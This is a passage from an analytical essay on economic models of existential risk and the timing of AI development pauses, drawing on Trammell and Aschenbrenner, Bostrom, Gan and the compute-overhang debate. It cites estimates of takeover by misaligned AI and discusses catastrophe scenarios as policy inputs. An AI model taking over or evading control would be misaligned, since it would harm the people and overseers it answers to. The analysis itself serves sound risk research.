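Let q be the long-run growth rate of output per person divided by the growth rate of population. Aschenbrenner uses a published range of 0.5 to 2 for q. If the safety requirement grows as consumption to the power ε/β, and ε/β exceeds 1 + q, the hazard keeps rising even with nearly everyone working on safety. A requirement that grows as the 4/3 power of consumption is therefore manageable anywhere in that range, while one that grows as the square is manageable only if q is above 1.

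The 2024 model drops the two sectors and lets technology itself drive the danger. The level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. Society takes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard becomes

δ = k · A^α · x^β.

Here α measures how fast the hazard grows with technology, and β how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. Society could then reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into safety. For example, if α = 1, β = 2 and technology quadruples, society must halve x to keep the hazard where it was, but it still consumes twice as much as before. If β were no larger than α, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero, which Trammell and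 Aschenbrenner also count as the end of civilisation.

### The Kuznets curve of risk

The cumulative hazard X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance that civilisation never destroys itself is e^(−X). Survival is possible only if X is finite. X is infinite if the hazard stays constant, however small, or falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the hazard has to fall faster than 1/t.

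Economists have proposed an "environmental Kuznets curve", in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive an "existential risk Kuznets curve" of the same shape. They imagine a planner who weighs consumption against safety and discounts the future, possibly heavily. While society is poor, the planner values extra consumption more than the future it puts at risk, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and a catastrophe would destroy more. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall.

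In this model, whether the hazard falls fast enough to keep X finite depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life, and the hazard falls exponentially, so X is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a positive constant. X is infinite in both of these cases. Most macroeconomic estimates support a γ above 1.

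In their illustration, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows at 2 percent a year. They set the present hazard at 0.1 percent a year to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises by 2 percent a year until about 2049, and in the long run falls by about 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving from now on is roughly 65 percent. This is not a forecast, because the inputs mix standard economic estimates with values chosen to make the illustration clear.

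### When faster growth lowers total risk

Suppose first that all the danger is state risk, so the hazard depends on which technologies exist and not on how quickly they arrive. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, and the risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there. The total risk is X = ∫ δ(A)/v dA, where δ(A) is the hazard at level A and v is the speed at which technology advances through that level. Doubling the speed halves the risk at every level, however steeply the hazard rises. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper, describes the trade-off: faster growth makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer dangerous years, because society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner.

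In the 2024 illustration, a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The planner can add to such a gain by spending more on safety before the growth arrives, which is worthwhile because people value the future more when they expect faster growth.

The 2019 simulation gives a similar result. In that model, faster population growth means more scientists and faster progress. Raising population growth from 1 to 2 percent for thirty years increases the chance of survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. The hazard is higher at first, though, and Aschenbrenner notes that someone looking at the data even hundreds of years later would conclude that the faster growth had been a mistake.

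This result holds only under several conditions. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration may make X finite. A permanent slowdown can make a finite X infinite, and complete stagnation always does, because the hazard then stays at a fixed positive level forever. Slow growth can also make catastrophe certain. With the values of the 2024 illustration, if technology grew only as a power of time, it would have to grow faster than t⁵ for the world to have any chance of lasting.

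Faster growth improves the odds of survival only if it also leaves technology permanently further ahead. Aschenbrenner simulates a boom in which population grows at 2 percent for 40 years and then not at all for another 40, ending at the size it would have reached without the boom. The boom lowers the probability of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because society spends time at a more dangerous level of technology without reaching safety any sooner.

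Finally, everything that affects the hazard must speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology while safety improves with calendar time. If technology is (1 + t)^0.5 and safety measures multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2), then X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5 but the safety measures do not speed up, X becomes infinite.

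This last condition matters for AI because a capability pause during which safety research continues is an unbalanced slowdown of this kind, so the argument against slowing everything does not apply to it. According to the paper itself, supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than any change in the overall pace of technological progress.

### Convexity in speed and convexity in capability

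Step risk comes from introducing new technologies, not from living with them. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly hazard by v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. If society's safety policy stays the same, faster progress lowers total step risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ equals 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, ζ equals 1, because each new technology is like one pull of the trigger and carries the same risk however soon it arrives.

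A hypothetical example combines state risk and step risk. AI has ten capability levels to climb, normally one a year. The state hazard is 0.005 a year and the step hazard is 0.02 a level, so the total over ten years is 10 × 0.005 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25. At half the speed, the climb takes twenty years. The state risk doubles to 0.10 and the step risk stays at 0.20, so the total rises to 0.30.

Suppose instead that the step hazard of each level is proportional to speed, perhaps because a hurried developer tests each system less. At half speed, the hazard drops to 0.01 per level. The total is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so slowing down lowers the risk.

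| Levels climbed per year | Total hazard if each step carries 0.02 | Total hazard if each step carries 0.02 × speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.425 |

The reversal happens because the yearly step hazard becomes convex in speed, v. With a fixed hazard per step, the yearly hazard rises linearly, as 0.02v. When the hazard per step is proportional to v, the yearly hazard is 0.02v², so doubling the speed quadruples it.

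This differs from convexity in capability, but the two are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the danger "accelerates". Suppose the step hazard rises with the square of the capability level, from 0.0005 at the first level to 0.05 at the tenth, regardless of speed. The ten steps now add 0.1925 in total, and halving the speed raises the overall figure from 0.2425 to 0.2925, the same increase of 0.05 as before. A convex curve over capability concentrates the danger at the highest levels, but it gives no reason to move through them slowly. If the state hazard also rises with capability, slowing down does more harm, since it means spending longer at the most dangerous levels.

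Someone who believes that each stronger system needs disproportionately more safety work needs a further premise to argue for slowing technology in general. One possible premise is that each advance is more dangerous when it is rushed. Another is that safety work proceeds at a pace that doesn't depend on technological progress, so slower progress would leave more of it done at each level of capability.

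An attentive planner can also weaken the effect of convexity in speed. In the 2024 model, once society has begun giving up consumption for safety, faster progress prompts stricter policy, so a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). That threshold is 5 with the values used earlier. Before that point, the threshold is 1.

According to the paper, its equation overstates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but every laboratory must buy its own protective equipment.

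The December 2025 version allows for convexity in speed too. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this convexity can limit the risk-minimising rate of growth, but add that the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. They write in their abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

The safest speed may also be very low. In the right-hand column of the table, it is √(0.005/0.02), or half a level a year. If the state hazard were a hundred times smaller, it would be one level every twenty years. We therefore can't infer from a positive safest speed whether the present pace is above or below it.

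### Whether society will buy enough safety

The planner in these models may be impatient, but it decides for the whole world and always strikes the balance it considers best. Aschenbrenner concedes that this is unrealistic. Safety is a global public good, which each country would prefer others to pay for. In an online discussion of his paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman makes the more damaging objection that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered, and may do so however rich they become. Wealth alone would then never make the risk start to fall. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that the risk from advanced AI depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical factors.

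Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down lowers risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. In a rough calculation of complete failure, the hazard starts at their figure of 0.1 percent a year and society never gives up any consumption for safety. The chance of a catastrophe then reaches one half after about 135 years if technology grows at 2 percent a year, about 84 years if it grows at 4 percent, and about 693 years if it stagnates completely. Catastrophe is eventually certain in all three cases, so growth makes no difference by their measure, though most people would still care about the extra centuries.

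Spending must also be able to improve safety. Drawing on cost estimates by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, the authors calculate that giving up $400 billion over a decade, about 0.06 percent of world consumption, could cut the hazard by more than 5 percent. That would put β above 86, far more than the 2 in their illustration. But the estimate covers only the first and cheapest measures. Long-run survival in the model depends on how much additional spending reduces the hazard when society already gives up most of what it could consume, and the authors say the estimate does not establish that β stays constant.

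*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) gives an example of spending that could backfire. With present technology, more labour cannot protect the Earth from a large asteroid. Research into deflecting asteroids might make this possible, but the same technology could steer an asteroid towards the Earth, so some of the people most worried about existential risk advise against developing it.

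### Whether growth ends in safety

Thorstad's larger doubt is about whether growth leads to safety. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity might get through. Thorstad points out that people who believe this usually think risk is high because new technology has brought new means of destruction. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. He thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument that this period will end safely, but he doubts the 2019 model for two reasons. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most, such as rogue AI and engineered pandemics, come from advances in technology. It also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally.

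Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model is robust to his criticism. It meets the first objection, since technology now raises the hazard directly and the hazard still eventually falls. It does not meet the second, and they list optimal policy among their caveats. They also assume, without showing, that safety spending can outpace the danger. The model therefore shows that growth could end in safety even if every new technology adds to the danger, but not that it will.

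They have another argument that does not require the safe ending to be likely. If the hazard is on course to fall towards zero, faster growth gets humanity to safety sooner. If it is not, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster growth can only help. This argument works if the hazard depends on technology alone, but fails if safety also depends on something that develops at its own pace. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as well as more powerful. If wisdom grows with time rather than with technology, slowing technology would give it time to catch up.

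Thorstad doubts that wisdom will be enough either. A world government, for example, would give large countries more reason to reduce risk, since they would count everyone's losses and not only their own. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so their incentive would grow less than sevenfold. Even for a country with 5 percent, it would grow only twentyfold, far less than he thinks a safe future requires. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks. In that case, the safety of that one system could matter more than how fast other technology grows.

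## Pausing now or pausing later with stronger models

Pausing frontier AI development once, for a limited time, requires much less agreement than slowing all technology, which would need nearly everyone to agree. A leading developer could give up a few months of its lead, or two governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a year. If only one such pause is available, somebody has to choose when to use it. An early pause produces knowledge that protects every later stage. A late pause gives researchers a stronger model to study, but it leaves the earlier stages unprotected, and the researchers have to work while a more dangerous system already exists.

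### Bostrom's phases

In the launch-date models, safety research reduces risk at the same rate every year. Bostrom drops this assumption later in his paper and splits the wait before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves undefined, is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and deployment at scale.

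In Phase 1, researchers have only weaker precursors of the final system. They can develop theory and techniques that seem likely to carry over, but they don't know which algorithms and architectures the final system will use, which limits what they can test. Once the system exists, they can run it in constrained environments, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, apply oversight methods to it, and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

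He expects the windfall to shrink as researchers solve the easiest problems. Very rapid progress (Phase 2a) might last weeks or months, and fast progress (2b) about another year. Progress would then return to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years (2c), after which only slow, fundamental research would remain (2d).

Under the launch rule from his simpler model, slower research raises the level of risk at which to launch. This threshold jumps when progress slows, so the best moment to launch is often the end of a fast phase. Suppose, using illustrative rates that aren't from the paper, that Phase 2a lasts three months at 90 percent a year, 2b lasts a year at 50 percent, and 2c follows at 10 percent.

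| Risk when the system first exists | Best delay at a constant 10% a year | Best delay with the phases | Risk at launch with the phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 3 months | 2.8% |
| 20% | 8 months | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 3 years | 19% |

A windfall makes a short pause worthwhile even when the risk is low, but a long one is hard to justify even when the risk is high. Bostrom's own scenarios follow the same pattern, and in many of them the best pause lasts some months or a few years.

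When he also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, the best plan is often to hurry through it and then pause briefly before deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the illustration, a system that starts at 20 percent risk launches at 5.6 percent. Another year of Phase 1 research, which cuts risk by 10 percent a year, would have lowered that by about half a percentage point. At the death rate he assumes, about 2.5 percent of the people now alive would have died in that year, so the extra year isn't worth it.

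The conclusion about Phase 1 depends on counting those ordinary deaths. If we replace the death rate with Binder's background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, reducing risk by half a percentage point is easily worth another year's wait. Both standards support a pause while risk is falling fast, but only Bostrom's supports rushing beforehand. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader complains that it should have made clear from the start how sensitive its conclusion is to its modelling assumptions, and the advice to hurry is a good example.

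A late pause also lets people respond to evidence. In another version of the model, nobody knows how risky the finished system is, and seven values from 1 to 99 percent are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers this estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. Such tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones, but Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

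But the world may become more dangerous just as AGI becomes possible. For instance, specialised systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between states enough to start a war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly at that point, they are more likely to rise than fall. When he assumes a doubled death rate from the start of Phase 2, the best pauses become somewhat shorter.

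### How a pause can go wrong

These results assume a pause that works as intended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and a few of them concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those calls could also discredit later warnings.

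Other dangers come from how a pause is implemented. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real risks. An exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less outside scrutiny. Enforcement might require a system of control that stays in place after it is no longer needed.

A short pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, waiting a few decades is in their own interest, and by then a new group with the same interest in waiting may have replaced them.

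Who pauses therefore matters as well as when. A frontrunner can use its own lead to pause without a new regulator. A government moratorium can outlast any developer's lead, but it may last too long, especially if it grows out of a political movement against superintelligence itself. A verified international ban could keep development from moving to the military, but it would stop development everywhere, which raises the risk of a permanent halt. Bostrom also describes a smaller agreement in which closely matched American and Chinese projects both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

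He gives no probabilities for these failures. The list shows that the method of pausing can matter more than a few months' difference in timing, but it doesn't show that pausing does more harm than good.

### Saving a lead until the end

Many people who want AI developers to pause at some point would prefer them to wait until AI is near human level. They argue that weaker systems are not catastrophically dangerous and that stronger ones will help with safety research. A developer that uses up its lead on an early pause will have none left when research is most productive. Bostrom adds that if the evidence of danger is very clear by then, the competitor catching up might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause.

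Advocates of pausing as soon as possible reply that a late pause is less likely to happen. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause. AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up capability research, perhaps by more, because AI tends to be best at tasks with easily measured results. A pause would also be harder to enforce if a few people with a strong model could do work that once took a large team.

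When the time came to decide, the developer would also have a strong incentive to rationalize continuing, because stopping would mean certain losses while the catastrophe it might prevent would still be uncertain. By then, AI may have changed society so much that plans made today no longer apply. But if AI starts to take people's jobs, voters may demand a pause that they would not support now.

Nearly all of these objections concern how likely a late pause is, not how valuable it would be if it happened. A more detailed model can estimate the benefit of waiting, and the objections can then be weighed against it.

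### Gan's model of a pause

Gan models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. On his index, its capability F rises from 0 (fully automated software engineering) to 1 (dominance over top experts). The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S),

where v is the speed at which capability rises, S is the safety stock, h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained.

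During a pause v is zero, so the step hazard disappears and only w = h(F) · e^(−S) remains. A month of pause is worth, as before,

mA − w,

the knowledge gained times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of standing still. In a longer pause, the hazard of standing still falls as knowledge accumulates. Gan allows for this by counting a pause of n months as (1 − e^(−mn))/m effective months. With his figures, 12 calendar months count as 7.48.

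In the scenario, the advance takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's lower figure of 40 percent assumes a regime of outside assessors and risk limits. Gan models this regime as a 12-month pause at the start. For this pause to lower the risk to 40 percent, a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard (m = 0.0861). The group also estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stood still. Gan therefore allows a year of delay.

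He adds his own assumptions that half of the hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range. He also assumes that stronger models speed up research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates. The lab doesn't reach the halfway point of the capability range until month 15.1, so most of the hazard falls in the last three months.

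The next table follows from Gan's formulas, with safety research at its usual level during the pause.

| Month | Capability | Hazard still ahead | Monthly hazard of standing still | Value of a month's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 1.304 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.660 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

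The hazard still ahead barely falls during the first year, so a pause loses value slowly at first. The hazard during a pause grows much faster, and exceeds the benefit of new knowledge from month 15.9. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast. A month's pause is then worth 0.255 at the start and remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If all computing power goes to customers, the lab learns only from work such as studying its deployed models, at half the usual rate, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

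On these figures, a month's pause at month 17 would be worth as much as one at the start only if Bostrom's windfall made safety research about 5.3 times as productive. Much of that increase would only offset the danger of operating the near-final model. If the lab could hold that model without any danger, research would need to be only about 2.1 times as productive. So the case for a pause just before deployment depends on whether the unreleased model is contained, as well as on how much researchers can learn from it.

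### When waiting is better

The value of a month falls throughout the scenario partly because Gan assumes that a month of research produces the same amount of knowledge at every capability level and that this knowledge never goes out of date. He then relaxes both assumptions, so that research may become three times as productive by the end of the climb and half of the knowledge may lose its value as capability rises from 0 to 1.

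For each combination, he finds the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the lab moves the computing power it uses for capability work to safety work. The lab then resumes its old pace, so the comparison leaves out any catch-up made possible by growth in computing power during the pause.

| Research productivity at the end | Knowledge kept across the climb | Best start | Fall in catastrophe risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall if it starts at the best time |
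|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting gains only 0.03 points in the third case and about three points in the fourth. A later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives to later models outweighs both the protection an earlier pause would have given in the meantime and any additional danger during the pause.

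More productive research isn't enough on its own to favor a later pause, because a year-long pause now already produces about 2.23 units of knowledge, which removes 89 percent of all later hazard if none of it fades. Extra knowledge can then reduce only the remaining 11 percent. If half of the knowledge has faded by the final model, the same pause removes only about 67 percent of that model's hazard, so extra knowledge can reduce the remaining 33 percent. Fading alone isn't enough either, because a short wait prevents little of it while each month of delay gives up some protection. When research also becomes more productive, the two effects multiply. By month 9.2, a month of research produces about 22 percent more knowledge than at the start, and about 14 percent more of it survives to each later model. The result is about 39 percent more useful knowledge, while only about 6 percent of the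 hazard has already passed.

A developer who can pause for only a few weeks has more reason to wait than one who can pause for a year, because a short pause leaves most of the later hazard in place for extra knowledge to reduce. A rough calculation with Gan's formulas suggests that if productivity triples and no knowledge fades, a pause of a few weeks is most valuable around month 11 or 12, when it is worth about a tenth more than at the start.

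Even in the case most favourable to waiting, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, halfway through the period, when capability has covered only 18 percent of its range. This supports doing some development before pausing, but not waiting for a finished system.

The gain from waiting is also small compared with the doubt about whether a late pause would happen. A late pause is worth 47.9 points and an immediate one 44.8, so waiting is better only if the late pause is at least 94 percent as likely to happen. On these numbers, pausing immediately is better if commercial pressure adds more than about a 6 percent chance that the late pause never happens.

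Gan and Bostrom also disagree about how long to pause. In this part of Gan's model, for any fixed start date, risk is lowest with either no pause or the longest one available. Studying a frozen model yields knowledge at a constant rate there, however long the pause lasts. In Bostrom's model, the rate drops after the first weeks or months and again after about a year. If Bostrom is right, the later months of a long early pause are worth less than Gan's figures suggest.

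### Timing on a fixed or convex requirement

Under Gan's risk ceiling, his formulas imply a requirement of zero units of safety knowledge at a quarter of the capability range, 1.38 at half, 2.78 at three quarters and 4.05 at the top. From the point where danger begins, this requirement curve is nearly a straight line on his capability index. Plotted against time, it is sharply convex because the lab crosses the last quarter of the range in one month.

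The worked example from the beginning, in which capability and the safety stock both grow by one unit a year, shows how the choice of curve affects when to pause. Suppose that half of the knowledge gained in a pause fades with every ten units of capability, and that research during a pause is twice as productive at C = 8 as at C = 0. These numbers are again only illustrative.

With the fixed requirement of 10 units from C = 8, a pause at the start has to last about 3.5 years, while a pause just before C = 8 has to last only one year. A five-year pause is long enough at either date. Waiting shortens the pause needed, but only if people know where the danger begins, because a developer that passes C = 8 without pausing is immediately two units short.

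With the convex requirement of 0.1C², a five-year pause only postpones the shortfall, whichever date it starts. A pause at C = 0 moves the shortfall from C = 10 to about C = 11.9, while a pause at C = 8 moves it to about C = 14.4. The later pause delays the shortfall more because more of the knowledge it produces is still useful at the capability levels where the requirement is high.

This calculation favours waiting more than Gan's does. It treats everything before the shortfall as acceptable, so delaying the pause to C = 8 has no downside, whereas Gan counts the hazard at every stage. The curve alone doesn't favour either date. If productivity stays constant and no knowledge fades, the shortfall on the convex curve begins at C = 13.7 whether the pause comes at C = 0 or at C = 8.

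### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan's working paper is dated November 2026. He discloses that he used AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of it. He relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, but treating its assessment regime as a 12-month pause is his own modelling choice.

The 75 percent figure is high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Scaling all hazards down to match a lower estimate makes a pause less valuable but leaves the best start dates unchanged, because the benefit of a pause and the danger during it shrink together.

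The speed of the advance has more effect. In an appendix, Gan reruns the scenario with a 36-month climb and the same overall risk. Starting the pause at month 0 is still best if no knowledge fades, whether or not research becomes more productive. If half fades, the best start moves to month 21.3, but waiting until then gains only about one percentage point. If productivity also triples, the best start is month 26.1, and the pause lowers the risk by 50.0 points instead of 43.8. That gain from waiting is about twice as large as in the 18-month version, but by month 26.1 capability has covered only about a quarter of its range.

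If safety research is less productive than the fitted value, a pause achieves less. A 12-month pause with extra safety research, placed at its best start, lowers the risk by 54.8 points in the main scenario, by 35.0 if productivity is half as high and by 20.8 if it is a quarter as high. (Here the lab keeps its full research share afterwards, so these figures also include some catch-up.)

Late pauses do worst if all danger ends when capability reaches 1, for example because an AI still under control helps to align its successors, since hardly any hazard is then left for them to reduce. Gan also tests the case where the final model's state hazard continues after the climb and declines only as safety research proceeds. In that case, a rule that makes capability research use models from about 21 months earlier, which slows development mainly near the end, lowers the risk by 29.8 points, compared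 with 6.8 in the main scenario. The risk reduction from the pause with extra safety research barely changes, from 54.8 points in the main scenario to 55.5.

According to the formula for the value of a month, a pause at month 17 would break even if about 1.46 units of hazard lay beyond the end of the scenario, slightly more than the total within it. With a fixed requirement, that much later hazard would be surprising once the safety stock was large enough. It is easier to imagine with a convex requirement, because later systems would need still more safety work. A convex requirement can therefore strengthen the case for a late pause, provided that development continues past the end of Gan's scenario.

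## Building frontier models early to avoid a later jump

Gan compares early and late pauses on the assumption that a lab resumes its old pace when a pause ends. Many opponents of a pause expect the lab to move faster. They argue that chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, that capability would jump once it ended, and that safety researchers would then get less time with powerful models than if nobody had paused. Some conclude that developers should build frontier models as early as possible to prevent this accumulation.

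Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in February 2023, which is reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He considers whether AGI will arrive soon or late and whether the takeoff (the climb from the first AGI to much stronger systems) will be slow or fast, and he thinks an early AGI with a slow takeoff is safest. Shorter timelines, in his view, make coordination easier and leave "less of a compute overhang", which makes a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff gives researchers time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe.

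OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the source of the passage, reports that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. But it also suggests that leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit growth in the compute they use for new models. Such a limit would leave some compute unused, so the statement doesn't treat overhang as a decisive objection to every kind of restraint.

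Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimates how large the backlog could become. Most proposals for a pause leave out hardware research, because chips have many other uses and stopping it would be politically harder. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all the added computing power for training as soon as the pause ended. Belrose accepts that a government could lift the pause gradually, but doubts that politics would allow a careful schedule. Even with a careful schedule, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

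A pause does harm in this way only if four conditions hold. The inputs to AI progress must keep growing while developers hold back. Developers must then turn the accumulated inputs into capability much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Safety research must depend on time spent with strong models, so that it can't be done beforehand. And the safety work lost in the jump must exceed the work gained during the pause. People who warn about overhang seldom estimate these two amounts, though whether the pause was a mistake depends on which is larger.

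### What people mean by overhang

The term "overhang" is older than the proposals to pause AI, and it originally described something that could happen even if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like intelligence proves extremely hard to write. When somebody writes it, there is so much cheap hardware that AIs can spread across it, soon outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines the term in nearly the same way in its entry *Hardware overhang*.

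An early breakthrough in AI software would have less hardware available to run on than a late one. Sandberg and Shulman argued in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that if an AI singularity happens, an early one will probably be slower and more predictable. This is a reason to work on AI software early, but equally a reason to slow chip production.

Others use "overhang" to refer to untapped algorithms. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* describes a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. A contributor to *Taboo "compute overhang"* means the gap between how much intelligence people get from the first AGI's compute and how much the AGI could get from the same compute after improving its own software. The contributor suggests that Altman may have meant something like this.

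In the debate about pauses, "overhang" usually refers to training that developers could do but don't. This is the only sense of the word in which restraint itself creates the overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says an overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed, especially by using more compute for training.

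Building frontier models early does not solve overhang in general, because a policy that reduces one kind of overhang can increase another. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tracks unused potential in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It concludes that if timelines are short, either stopping software research or increasing investment can greatly raise the maximum speed of a takeoff. More investment now leaves less money waiting to be spent, but it also pays for machines that could run more AI researchers when the takeoff begins.

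### How fast developers could use up a backlog

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reply that LessWrong writer RobertM drafted in August 2023 and published later, divides the case that a pause does net harm into two claims. The first is that most progress in alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman level. The second is that capability would rebound so fast after a pause that the world would reach any given level having done less alignment work than it would have without the pause. RobertM disputes only the second.

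Suppose capability can either rise by one point in each of ten periods, or stay at zero for nine periods and then rise by ten points in the last. The smooth path gives researchers more time with strong models. But preferring it for that reason assumes that danger begins only at ten points, rather than at two, seven or nine, and that the backlog built up during the pause would produce all ten points at once. Pausing at zero also has a clear advantage if the smooth path would reach dangerous capability before the pause ends.

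RobertM expects the rebound after a pause to be slow because the pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress. Companies would spend less on chips, research and supporting infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missed work also has to happen in sequence, so it might take almost as long after a pause as it would have without one. If developers would normally take about two years to move through the most informative levels of capability, they would have to catch up within months, or a year at most, for researchers to lose much time.

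RobertM cites the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence that a pause would not remove every bottleneck. The shortage shows that chip supply was limiting development, but not that chips would stay scarce during a pause. Chip factories would keep producing, and companies buy chips to run the models they already have. A cap on the largest training runs could leave that demand intact, whereas a halt to all frontier development would probably reduce investment more. How fast capability rebounds after a pause therefore depends partly on what the pause forbids.

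AI Impacts considers two simple models of what happens when a lab's pause ends. In one, the lab returns to an underlying curve of progress. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between these, and suggests asking how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, computing power matters most, and a lab could quickly take advantage of any that had built up. If it would have been much worse, developers had to learn many things in the meantime, and a paused lab would have to learn their equivalents later.

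Progress in AI also makes further progress easier. Better models speed up research and bring in revenue to pay for larger training runs, and visible success attracts staff and investors. A developer that stops building stronger models loses some of this help, so it is less likely to catch up fully than comparing hardware alone would suggest.

How a pause ends also matters. Unused potential does no harm while the limit stays in force and developers can't evade it. It becomes dangerous if a government suddenly repeals the limit, a court strikes it down, or it expires on a fixed date with nothing to replace it. AI Impacts recommends planning for what follows a ceiling on training compute, such as by raising the ceiling gradually or requiring safety audits. It also points out that the overhang objection clearly doesn't apply to some other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive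 or slowing the spread of ideas.

### Whether building early prevents jumps

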